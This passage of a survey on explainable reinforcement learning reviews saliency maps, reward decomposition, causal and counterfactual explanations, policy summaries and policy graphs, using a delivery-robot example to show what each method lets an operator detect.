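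Breakout players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through it. The maps were bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks were moved left and intensified when they were moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

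In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to decide where to go next. To test this, researchers reset the display at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less over the first 1,000 steps under every change, usually because it died early, though the size of the drop varied. The score's saliency over time stayed close to its original pattern. For maps based on masking objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was statistically significant for only one of the four changes.

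The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the saliency map as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Across 1,000 frames, there was little or no relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

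Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but cannot support an explanation by themselves. Their evidence covers only two games and one type of agent, but it justifies that conclusion. It doesn't show that the maps were false. In Breakout, a network that had learned about a tunnel in one particular place would produce the same results, and the mistake would be to assume it had learned a general concept of tunnels. The Amidar map correctly indicated that the agent relied on the score, a surprising result, since tampering with the score did harm its play. But the map didn't predict how much harm each kind of tampering would do, which an operator would need to know. The enemy pattern was largely the observer's interpretation.

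This also supports the usual defence of saliency maps, that they suggest hypotheses worth testing. Few people would think of changing a score display if a map hadn't highlighted it. Greydanus and colleagues noticed from their maps that weak Ms. Pac-Man agents were not tracking the ghosts. They then looked at the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty for being caught.

### Whether the maps depend on the network

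Huber and colleagues ran a more basic check. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. A map that barely changes can't be describing what the network learned. They tested five methods on deep Q-network agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each, and most methods passed. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little after they randomized the output layer, although that layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action. Calculating the score from the chosen action alone largely removed the problem, which independently supports Puri and colleagues' complaint.

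A second test started with an obscured screen and uncovered the pixels in order of saliency, to measure how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned. The results depended heavily on how the test obscured the screen. In Pac-Man, SARFA's maps scored 1.70 when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.06 for random maps. When the hidden pixels were random noise, SARFA's maps scored −0.74 and random maps −0.22. In two other games, random maps scored higher than every standard method under noise. When Huber and colleagues also used noise to create SARFA's maps, the maps scored much higher under noise but lost their advantage with black pixels. A map therefore shows how sensitive an agent is to one way of hiding pixels, and a map made with black squares may not suit an operator who is worried about glare.

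### Rerunning the whole task

Several recent methods test an attribution by removing the inputs it highlights. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) masks the regions that its maps highlight and measures how much less likely the policy's chosen action becomes, which tests only a single step. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) removes inputs from a robot policy, reruns the entire task from the same starting point and records whether the robot succeeds. Rankings based on whole runs were better at identifying the inputs the task needed than rankings based on the immediate change in action. Every method scored low when the robot kept only its top-ranked inputs, so the rankings are little help in identifying which inputs are enough. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) similarly disconnects one input from a treatment policy and recalculates the patient's chance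 of survival in a mathematical model. These methods address the third row of the table above, which matters most to an operator, but they need a simulator, a model or a robot that can safely fail many times.

An operator might also hope to detect bad actions by checking whether the attribution map highlights the wrong part of the input. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) describes a way to measure whether this works for robots that follow spoken or written directions. It compares how often the attribution falls on the correct landmark when the action is acceptable and when it is not. If the two rates are about equal, attribution to the correct landmark does not help the operator tell acceptable actions from bad ones.

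To test attribution methods against known answers, Maier and colleagues rebuild the Atari console in a form that gradient-based methods can analyse. Their version matches a reference emulator exactly on 64 games, and every step from joystick to pixel is known. So far they have demonstrated the idea only on the path from joystick to screen. The known mechanism is also that of the console rather than a trained agent, so a method could pass this test and still fail on a policy network.

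A language-model agent's inputs are earlier messages, tool results and its own reasoning. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides this history into components to assign each a share of the responsibility for an action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), however, argues that no single ranking of the inputs can answer every question about an action. When an agent acts on a reservation, for example, a policy instruction explains why it used a particular tool, but the reservation number came from a different part of the history.

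### The same inputs, different futures

Even a correct attribution does not show which outcome an agent is avoiding. Suppose a second delivery robot never falls but slows down on wet floors, so the short route takes it 9 steps. It values the short route at $20 - 9 = 11$, the same as the first robot does with its 10% risk of falling. Hiding the moisture reading raises this value to 18 for both robots. Both take the long route, and SARFA gives the moisture reading a score of 0.97 for both. If furniture blocks the long route, the operator can safely send the second robot down the short one, but the first would have a 10% chance of falling, and the operator could not tell that from its attribution scores.

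## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

An operator could tell the two robots apart by asking why each took the long route rather than the short one. The answer would be a *contrastive explanation*, which compares an agent's action with a named alternative in the same situation, usually by the consequences the agent expects from each.

A *counterfactual state* is a changed situation in which the agent would have chosen the alternative. For the delivery robot, it might be the same junction with a dry floor. Researchers often use the word "counterfactual" both for such states and for comparisons of the expected consequences of two actions. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a comparison of two routes from one starting point, while *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an altered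 game screen. The difference matters for checking an explanation. Running the policy on the altered screen shows whether the agent acts differently there. A claim about expected consequences has to match what the agent expects, and even if it does, those expectations may be wrong.

### Splitting an action value by type of reward

The delivery robot's action values, 14 for the long route and 11 for the short one, show which route it prefers but not why. However, its designer built the reward from three parts: points for delivery, for steps and for falls. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep such parts separate during training. The agent learns one action value $Q_c$ for each reward type $c$ and chooses the action with the highest sum:

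$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a), \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

This separates the two robots. The table also includes the robot that wrongly puts the risk of a fall at 2%.

| Expected points | Delivery | Steps | Falling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route, any of the robots | 20 | −6 | 0 | 14 |
| Short route, first robot (10% risk of a fall) | 18 | −2 | −5 | 11 |
| Short route, robot that slows down | 20 | −9 | 0 | 11 |
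| Short route, robot that estimates a 2% risk | 19.6 | −2 | −1 | 16.6 |

To explain a preference for action $a_1$ over $a_2$, the method subtracts one row from the other: $\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$. For the first robot, subtracting the short route's values from the long route's gives +2 for delivery, −4 for steps and +5 for falling, a total of +3. For the robot that slows down, the whole difference of +3 comes from steps. The operator therefore knows that if furniture blocks the long route, the robot that slows down can safely take the short one.

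Three numbers are easy to read, but the reward for the video game Dota 2 has more than ten parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Let $d$ be the total size of the drawbacks, meaning the negative differences. The explanation lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all of them:

$$\mathrm{MSX}^{+} = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

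The first robot's only drawback is the 4 extra steps, so $d = 4$. Falling contributes 5, which is more than $d$, so the explanation can leave out delivery. A second set, $\mathrm{MSX}^{-}$, contains just enough drawbacks to show why every listed advantage is necessary. Here it contains only steps. If the advantages were 5 and 3 and the drawbacks 4 and 2, both advantages would be necessary. $\mathrm{MSX}^{-}$ would then need both drawbacks, because neither alone exceeds the larger advantage of 5.

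### Errors that show up in the parts

The robot that estimates a 2% risk prefers the short route. Subtracting the long route's values from the short route's gives −0.4 for delivery, +4 for steps and −1 for falling, so the robot's minimal sufficient explanation is that saving steps outweighs the risk of falling. This explanation accurately describes why the robot made a bad decision. An operator who knows that the short route crosses an icy ledge could spot the mistake from the falling estimate, but not from the total of 16.6. The penalty for a fall is 50 points, so an estimate of −1 implies one fall in 50 trips, which is far too few for an icy ledge.

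This only works if the operator knows more about the ledge than the robot does. Other errors can be spotted without such knowledge. When Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to play LunarLander, one agent's estimates for some penalties were large and positive, although a penalty can never add points. They would probably have missed this if they had looked only at the total. They traced the fault to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It had produced small positive values early in training, which later updates amplified.

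They also found that two agents that landed well were paying almost no attention to crashing. Near the landing pad, where the crash penalty should have mattered most, the decisive parts were the *shaping rewards* for speed and distance, which designers add to guide learning. That is useful to know before changing the shaping rewards or moving the agent to a place where slow and close no longer means safe. These were case studies by the method's inventors, who were looking for faults in their own agents. (A parallel study tested non-experts.)

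Each part is only as informative as its label. If the delivery robot learned to touch the doorstep sensor and keep the parcel, its breakdown would still show +20 for "delivery", because the designer gave that name to the points the sensor triggers.

The parts also have to describe the same future. In an earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, each part learned as if the agent would from then on pursue that reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained such an agent in a small grid world, where it stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the run ended. Moving up would have collected the treasure but ended the run. After a bump into the wall, the treasure part assumed that the agent would go up next and the gold part assumed that it would go for some gold elsewhere, so the sum counted both. The calculation came out the same at every step. Their own training rule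 avoids this by first finding the action $a^{+}$ with the highest *total* value in the next state $s'$. It then moves each part towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^{+}).$$

The parts provably converge to the correct values when the agent can store every state and action in a table. For neural networks, the evidence is only experimental. In the grid world, where the true values could be calculated, the network's estimates ended up very close to them.

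### When the values do not choose the action

A decomposed deep Q-network chooses actions by summing its component value estimates, so those estimates show what the choice was based on. Many other agents have an *actor-critic* design, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and a second, the critic, estimates future reward to train the actor. Deleting the critic after training would not change what the agent does. Splitting the critic's estimate may therefore describe an action's consequences well without describing how the agent chose it. A policy trained purely by imitation may have no value estimates to split.

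Alabdulkarim and colleagues work around this by training an extra network, called an *influence predictor*, for each source of reward, using the agent's experience. When a user asks why the agent didn't go another way, the system simulates both routes and compares the predictors' average outputs along each. It might report that the other route passes through a region influenced by dangerous blue obstacles.

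To test faithfulness, Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the predictors' outputs and checked whether the result favoured the action the agent took. In a simple grid world, the two matched 72% of the time, or 76% when a trained classifier combined the outputs. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one predictor gave a strong signal. The researchers attribute the disagreements to states that the agent rarely visited in training. The training rule may also contribute. As in the hybrid reward architecture, each grid-world predictor assumes that the agent will pursue that predictor's source of reward, and it treats penalties as positive amounts. A predictor for falls would therefore estimate how soon the delivery robot could fall if it were trying to, rather than its risk of falling under its real policy.

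People still found the explanations useful. In a study with 81 participants, 85.7% of those who saw each route's value split by source correctly predicted the agent's direction in both scored rounds, compared with 55.0% of those who received no explanation. Another group saw only the average value of each route, for example 9.84 for up and 9.66 for down, and 66.7% of them got both right. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that splitting values by source works better than showing totals.

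### Chains of cause and effect

Explanations in terms of points are awkward, and an operator would rather hear that the robot went to the charger so that it could reach the last customer. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, produce such explanations from an *action influence model*, a graph whose nodes are quantities in the environment and whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. Each arrow is labelled with the action that causes the effect. A person draws the arrows. During the agent's training, regression on its recorded experience estimates how strong each effect is.

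The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the variables that bring reward, and reports only the first and last links. To answer "Why not build barracks?", it uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, then reports how they differ from the actual conditions. In the example, the agent had one supply depot and the comparison state had three. The program answers that building a supply depot is more desirable because having more depots serves the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

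This explanation describes the game sensibly, but it is less clear that it explains the agent's choice. The graph represents how actions change the environment, not how the network chooses them. An agent that built depots at random could receive much the same explanation. Madumal and colleagues partly address this by using the model to predict the agent's next action. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 72.1% in LunarLander and 56.9% for a simulated walker, whose continuous movements the method cannot handle properly. The StarCraft II explanations therefore at least fit what the agent did, but there is less reason to trust the LunarLander ones.

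Their user study also used the StarCraft II agent. They divided 120 people evenly among four conditions, showed them clips of the agent playing, and let them ask "why" and "why not" questions. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
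| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The plain causal chains did significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034), but the detailed version did not. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned little about the agent from watching it. Giving no points for "I don't know" hardly changed the averages, which then correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal chains and 4.2 without explanations. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that building trust may take more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player, in which case it would be a good sign that the explanations did not increase trust.

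A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), collected 240 explanations that people wrote after watching the agent. Most referred to a later action that the current one makes possible, as in "you need an army to attack". The follow-up model therefore adds a network that predicts this later action. It also adds a decision tree to represent the agent's policy, which was missing from the original graph. The tree is a surrogate, so it describes the policy only as accurately as it matches the agent. In a study with 90 people, the new model did better than two baselines.

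Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the graph by hand is another weakness. They argue that the direction of a cause is much easier to specify than its strength, and that the choice can be tested against data. That is plausible for nine named variables in a game, but a camera image has no named variables to connect. Regression also can't add an arrow that the designer forgot, so if nobody drew a link from wet floors to falls, the delivery robot's explanations would never include it.

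*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) avoids hand-drawn graphs by using a graph of the calculation that turns a mathematical description of the task into a policy. The graph's variables can be features of the state, rewards, values of future states or the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A variable counts as a cause of an action if changing it, possibly together with others, would change the action, and an algorithm called MeanRESP scores how responsible each cause is. For the robot with the mistaken estimate, this method could identify the 2% as a cause, since any figure above about 5.7% would send the robot the long way. With reward decomposition, the operator would have to work that out from the −1.

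One of their test cases shows how this could reveal a badly designed objective. A simulated robot could travel to several goals or stop for repairs. When each repair lost the robot 1 point, the rewards at two goals both caused it to turn left. When each repair earned it 2 points, only one of those rewards still mattered. The robot had learned to collect points by repairing itself over and over, so it would never reach the other goal.

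The method is exact only for tasks with a limited number of steps and relies on approximations otherwise. More importantly, it explains a calculation that a network trained by trial and error may never have performed. Nashed and colleagues asked 189 people to rank explanations of a simulated car's lane and speed changes. People preferred the causal explanations to those from older methods that used the same kind of information, but the study didn't test whether they understood the car or predicted its behavior any better.

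### Changing the situation instead of the action

A counterfactual state $s'$ differs as little as possible from a given state $s$ but leads the policy to choose another action $a'$, so that $\pi(s') = a'$. Finding one doesn't require value estimates or a causal graph. Huber and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man agent that takes a detour to a pill. If the agent takes the direct path once a ghost is removed from the image, it was probably avoiding the ghost. If it still takes the detour, it may not have found the shorter path.

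Their method, GANterfactual-RL, sorts recorded screens by the action the agent chose in each. It then trains an image generator to turn a screen from one group into a similar screen that could belong to another group. It also trains a second network to distinguish generated screens from real ones and to identify which action group each belongs to, which pushes the generator towards realistic screens that fit the requested action. The training also penalises unnecessary changes.

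When the researchers fed the generated screens back to five agents, between 46% and 70% of the screens produced the requested action, depending on the agent. For an earlier method by Olson and co-authors, the figure was 17% to 28%. A screen that doesn't produce the requested action misrepresents the agent, however realistic it looks. The test was slightly artificial because these agents normally see the last four frames, and the researchers had to supply four copies of a single generated frame, so nothing moved. An operator's system could run the same check and discard the screens that fail.

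Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, object that a small change in a picture can be a huge change in the task. Two positions on either side of a wall look almost alike but may be many moves apart. Their method looks for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state $x$ to one in which the agent chooses $a'$, and scores each sequence on three quantities:

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

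$R$ is the number of actions. $F$ is 1 minus the probability that the agent's own policy would take them all. Gajcin and Dusparic call $F$ fidelity, but it is unrelated to a surrogate's agreement rate. $S$ is the probability that the agent will *not* choose $a'$ after those actions, since the environment may have changed randomly along the way. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts, and a tree search looks for the lowest total.

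Suppose the delivery robot can also wait at the wet junction, and its policy waits with probability 0.2 at each step. In 7 of 10 simulations, the floor dries after two waits and the robot then takes the short route. For this sequence, $R = 2$, $F = 1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$ and $S = 0.3$. The high $F$ counts against the sequence because the robot rarely waits twice in a row, so it would rarely reach the short route this way.

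In a 5 × 5 grid game, GANterfactual-RL returned a state for every request, but the agent took the requested action in only 58% of them, and only 76% were possible under the rules. All of RACCER's states met both conditions, but it found a state for only 75.4% of requests. In about two thirds of the failures, the request was for an action that a well-trained agent would never need, so the lack of an answer was informative. GANterfactual-RL was at a disadvantage because it was designed for images.

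Gajcin and Dusparic then compared the two methods in a study with 121 people. Those who saw RACCER's states predicted 76.2% of the agents' actions correctly, and those who saw GANterfactual-RL's predicted 70.9%. The difference is statistically significant, but every group saw explanations, so the study can't show how much either method helped. Huber and colleagues included a group without explanations in their study, which asked participants to identify what mattered most to three Pac-Man agents. Participants scored 1.65 out of 3 with GANterfactual-RL, compared with 0.8 without explanations. Neither method's advantage extended to choosing the right agent for a given purpose. Huber and colleagues point out that this also takes knowledge of the game, since the Pac-Man agent that survives longest isn't necessarily the one that scores most.

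It is debatable whether a counterfactual should have to be reachable. Someone who wants the robot to behave differently on its next trip needs a state that can come about. But an engineer investigating yesterday's turn may learn most from the same junction with a dry floor, even if nothing the robot does could dry it. RACCER originally searched only forward in time. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adds a version that changes the agent's earlier actions instead, to find which changes would have led it to act differently now.

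They compared GANterfactual-RL with three versions of RACCER on a simulated bike-sharing system, in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. All the states RACCER produced were plausible, but only 82% of those from GANterfactual-RL were, because it sometimes broke basic constraints such as a station's capacity. After many hours of training, GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond per explanation, while RACCER took between 35 and 191 seconds. That is too slow for an operator deciding whether to stop a robot at a junction, but fast enough for an engineer reviewing the decision the next day.

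The explanations may also be hard to use. The bike-sharing agent observes 38 features, and the counterfactual states differed from the original in 31% to 69% of them on average, or roughly 12 to 26. An operator who learns that the agent would have moved different bikes if 26 features had been different still doesn't know which of them mattered. Gajcin and colleagues have not yet tested these explanations on people.

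## Summarising how an agent behaves across situations

Someone deciding whether to buy the delivery robot, or how closely to supervise it, needs to know how it generally behaves, not just why it took one turn. A week of footage would answer many of their questions, but most of it would show the robot walking down an empty corridor. A *policy summary* is a small set of situations, clips or groups of similar states, chosen to convey an agent's overall behaviour. Its value depends on what it includes, and the best-known method selects this using the agent's own estimates of future reward.

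### Clips of the moments with most at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouts use to judge players. Their algorithm scores the importance of a state $s$ as the gap between the agent's best and worst action values there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A large gap means that a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's expected reward. While the agent runs in a simulator, the algorithm keeps the highest-scoring states so far, replacing the lowest whenever it finds a higher-scoring one. In the experiments it kept five states from 50 games and showed each in a clip of 40 steps, so that viewers could see what happened before and after the choice.

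The most important moments in a game often look alike. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state scores higher. A less important but different situation can therefore stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested the clips on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and picked one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the basic version when people compared the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since people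 chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but, in the second experiment, felt no more confident in their choices. Neither experiment tested whether people could predict an agent's mistakes.

The formula counts actions that the agent would never consider, a weakness that Amir and Amir acknowledge. Suppose the delivery robot could also step off a loading dock at the junction, for −51 points. The gap between its best and worst actions would be 65, although its real choice is between routes worth 14 and 11. Later versions subtract the second-best value from the best, which gives 3.

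In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether saliency maps make such clips more informative. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for the normal score, one only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. They split 133 people into four groups, who saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at naming the objects that mattered most to each agent. The maps made no significant difference, although written descriptions of the agents' strategies tended to be best when people saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers.

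Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of states mattered more than the maps. They also point out that studies of single-action explanations must choose which actions to explain, and that this choice may affect what people learn. This concern applies to many of the user studies in the previous two sections. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), combined the clips with value estimates split by type of reward.

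### Errors the agent does not know about

The delivery robot that wrongly puts the risk of a fall at 2% expects the two routes at the junction to differ by only 2.6 points. At the top of a staircase, the same robot might expect −51 points for walking on and 12 for turning back, a gap of 63. When its battery is nearly flat, going to the charger could make a difference of about 20 points. A five-clip summary would probably show the robot handling stairs and batteries sensibly and leave out the junction, where it errs.

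If the real risk is 10%, this omission is defensible. The correct gap is 3, so the error loses only 3 points per trip on average. If ice on the ledge raises the risk to 30%, the short route is worth −3 points, 17 fewer than the long one. But as long as the robot assumes a 2% risk, its gap remains 2.6 and the junction's score stays the same, however dangerous the route becomes.

This is a general problem with selecting states by the agent's estimates. An agent that underestimates a danger also underestimates how important it is to avoid it, so the mistake that causes a bad decision also keeps that decision out of the summary. Amir and Amir note that weak agents may fail to recognise states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents.

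HIGHLIGHTS is better suited to finding a wrong goal. A robot that has learned to touch the doorstep sensor and carry the parcel away expects 20 points from that touch, so the gap at the doorstep would be large and the clip would show the robot leaving with the parcel.

Even a clip of the junction might not reveal the 2% error. At a 30% risk, the robot crosses safely seven times in ten, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would tend to keep only one of several near-identical clips, so the clip it keeps might show a safe crossing. Studies of structured reviews have tested whether people notice a fault when a clip does show it.

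### Where two agents disagree

A second agent can provide a judgement that the first one lacks. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents a method for people choosing between agents. Separate summaries are poorly suited to this choice because two competent agents may rate the same moments as important and act the same way in all of them.

Their algorithm lets one agent, the leader, act in a simulator and asks the other at every step what it would do. When the answers differ, the simulator follows the second agent for a few steps, records where it gets to, then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. The agents later swap roles. To rank the disagreements, the algorithm rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1 and adds the two agents' values for each state to get $V(s)$. If $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the states that the two agents reach after the same number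 of steps, the importance of the disagreement is

$$|V(s_L) - V(s_D)|.$$

Amitai and Amir tested this with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. People who saw disagreements were significantly better at identifying the stronger agent in all three pairings. Those who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries often answered incorrectly, apparently because one clip showed the best agent hopping between logs in a way that looked indecisive. In a second study, 45 people judged which traits were stronger in simulated drivers. Disagreements led to significantly more correct answers in only one of two comparisons, partly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of one driver happened to show it in the same lane.

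A second robot that knows the true risk would take the long route, unlike the flawed robot, so the algorithm would find the junction however small the gap, but it could still rank the junction low. Suppose the true risk is 10% and each branch lasts one step. The flawed robot then values its position on the short route 2.6 points above the second robot's position on the long route, while the second robot values it 3 points below. The algorithm adds these differences, which nearly cancel, leaving an importance of 0.4 before rescaling. If the true risk is 30%, the second robot's difference is 17 points and the importance is 14.4. The formula gives more importance to disagreements in which both agents agree afterwards about who ended up better off, but a false belief about danger may leave them disagreeing about that too. Running both branches to the end many times and counting the falls would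 avoid this problem.

The second agent must also not make the same error. Two robots trained on the same dry floors would both take the short route, so there would be no disagreement to show.

### Graphs and state machines

A summary can also cover every recorded situation by merging similar ones. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) turns a policy into a graph. Each node is an *abstract state*, a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow shows the probability of moving from one group to another.

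The method first groups states by the agent's action. It then splits the groups by yes-or-no features, such as "battery low", that affect how much future reward the agent expects. The importance of feature $f$ within a group $c$ is

$$I_f(c) = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1},$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average expected rewards of states without and with the feature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of such states in the group. The splitting stops when no feature's importance exceeds a set threshold. The method then counts recorded moves between groups to get the probabilities on the arrows.

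This counting can help reveal the flawed robot's mistake. Suppose the ledge is icy on one trip in five, with a 30% risk of a fall, and dry otherwise, with a 2% risk. The robot expects 16.6 points either way, so ice has an importance of zero and all these trips share a node. But the arrow from that node to a fall would show the robot's actual fall rate, about 7.6%. An operator could see that this is above the 5.7% at which the short route stops being worthwhile, and that ice is not among the features that define the node. The graph would not show that about four in five of the falls happened on ice. To show the 7.6% rate, it would also need records from the building, because records from training on dry floors would give a fall rate of only 2%.

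Topin and Veloso tested their graphs on an invented manufacturing task with 32,768 states. The method correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time, even with records of only 10% of the states the agent could act in. When the task involved chance, predictions of the agent's later actions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. Topin and Veloso calculated the policies and expected rewards exactly, so the tests can't show how well the grouping works when an agent's estimates are wrong. They did not run a user study. The policy graphs in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) don't depend on an agent's estimates, because they use only what it does and what happens next and assume nothing about its internal workings.

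Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted policies with a memory into *finite-state machines*. A finite-state machine is a list of memory states, with an action for each and arrows showing which observations lead from one state to the next. To build one, they trained small networks to compress the policy's memory and observations into a limited set of codes, then recorded which memory code followed which. An earlier method reduced such machines to the fewest possible states, but this merged game situations that a person would see as unrelated. Danesh and colleagues instead collapsed only sequences of states without a branch, which preserved the decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent observes.

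For an agent that won Pong with the maximum score of 21, a machine with 384 states was reduced to one decision point. Its branches corresponded to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. An attribution map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could wrongly suggest that the agent was aiming. Danesh and colleagues deleted all but one branch, and the machine still scored 21. They could do the same in all seven Atari games they tried without losing points, so each machine could play a fixed sequence of moves without using the screen.

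This makes it more plausible that Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent had also learned a fixed series of moves. It also gives an operator reason to doubt that an agent with a perfect score can respond to the ball. But a fixed sequence could work only because the games contained no randomness. In LunarLander, which involves chance, 184 of 195 decision points remained in one machine. In randomised Atari games, the machines were often too large to analyse.

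### Descriptions in words

Viewers have to work out the pattern in clips for themselves, and clips suit visual tasks much better than tasks such as a personal assistant's. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write the summary. They recorded 50 runs of each of seven agents in simple grid worlds, used fixed rules to turn every observation and action into text, and gave the log to GPT-4 Turbo. The model described one agent as following the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle.

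To check the accuracy of the generated descriptions, six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. Counting partial matches as half, the generated descriptions covered 81.4% of the students' points. The students endorsed 81.9% of the generated points. They rejected, for example, a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls.

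These figures measure agreement with people who had watched the agents only briefly, so they are a weak test for rare errors. One agent that had to unlock a door failed in 7% of its runs, but the main insights Admoni and colleagues list for it include its efficiency and "near-maximal" rewards and omit these failures. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS clips, but participants were not significantly better at matching the text to the right agent than at matching the clips.

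A language model may also describe what a sensible agent would do instead of what the agent actually does. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) found this in *Understanding Your Agent* when they generated explanations of single actions in a simulated rescue task. One type of agent walked a fixed pattern and ignored the victims. When the language model received sample states and actions, which is roughly what SySLLM uses, only 5% of its explanations identified this strategy. This rose to 80% when it received the relevant rules from a decision tree that imitated the agent. The samples were small and newer models may do better, but operators especially need accurate descriptions of agents that behave strangely. People were no less likely to prefer explanations that contained invented facts, so their approval doesn't show that an explanation is accurate.

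### Clips chosen by doubt or by the operator

Summaries can also select moments when the agent is unsure. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that situations in which an agent is indecisive could reveal its limitations, while confident ones show what it can do. This helps to find errors that make the agent unsure, but the flawed robot is fairly sure of its choice. If it chose between the routes at random, with probabilities computed from their values by SARFA's method, a gap of 2.6 would still send it down the short route 93% of the time. If it has no sensor for ice, an icy ledge and a dry one look identical to it, so any measure of its doubt would be the same for both.

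Another approach chooses examples by what a viewer could infer from them. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) contrasts selecting examples by importance with *machine teaching*, which picks examples that would let a learner work out what the agent is rewarded for. Related methods pick examples that would let the learner reconstruct the policy itself. An operator who knows about the ice would expect the robot to take the long route, so a summary meant to correct this expectation would have to include the junction. Designing such a summary requires a realistic model of what the operator already believes.

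It may be simpler to let the operator ask for information. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) proposed treating summaries as a collaboration between agents and people. An operator could request every clip in which the robot crosses the ledge, and the robot's estimates would not affect the selection. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people could question a language model about an agent's action. They found this helpful when the agent did something unexpected, but not when it behaved as they expected. Questions therefore work best for hazards that the operator already suspects. An operator would have no reason to ask about a robot that takes the obvious short route across a ledge nobody knows to be icy.

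## Policies written as rules, decision trees and programs

An operator who could read the delivery robot's policy would not need to know which clips to ask for. Suppose the whole policy were a decision tree with two tests. If the battery is below 20%, the robot goes to the charger. Otherwise, it takes the short route if it estimates the risk of a fall to be below 5.7%, and the long route if not.

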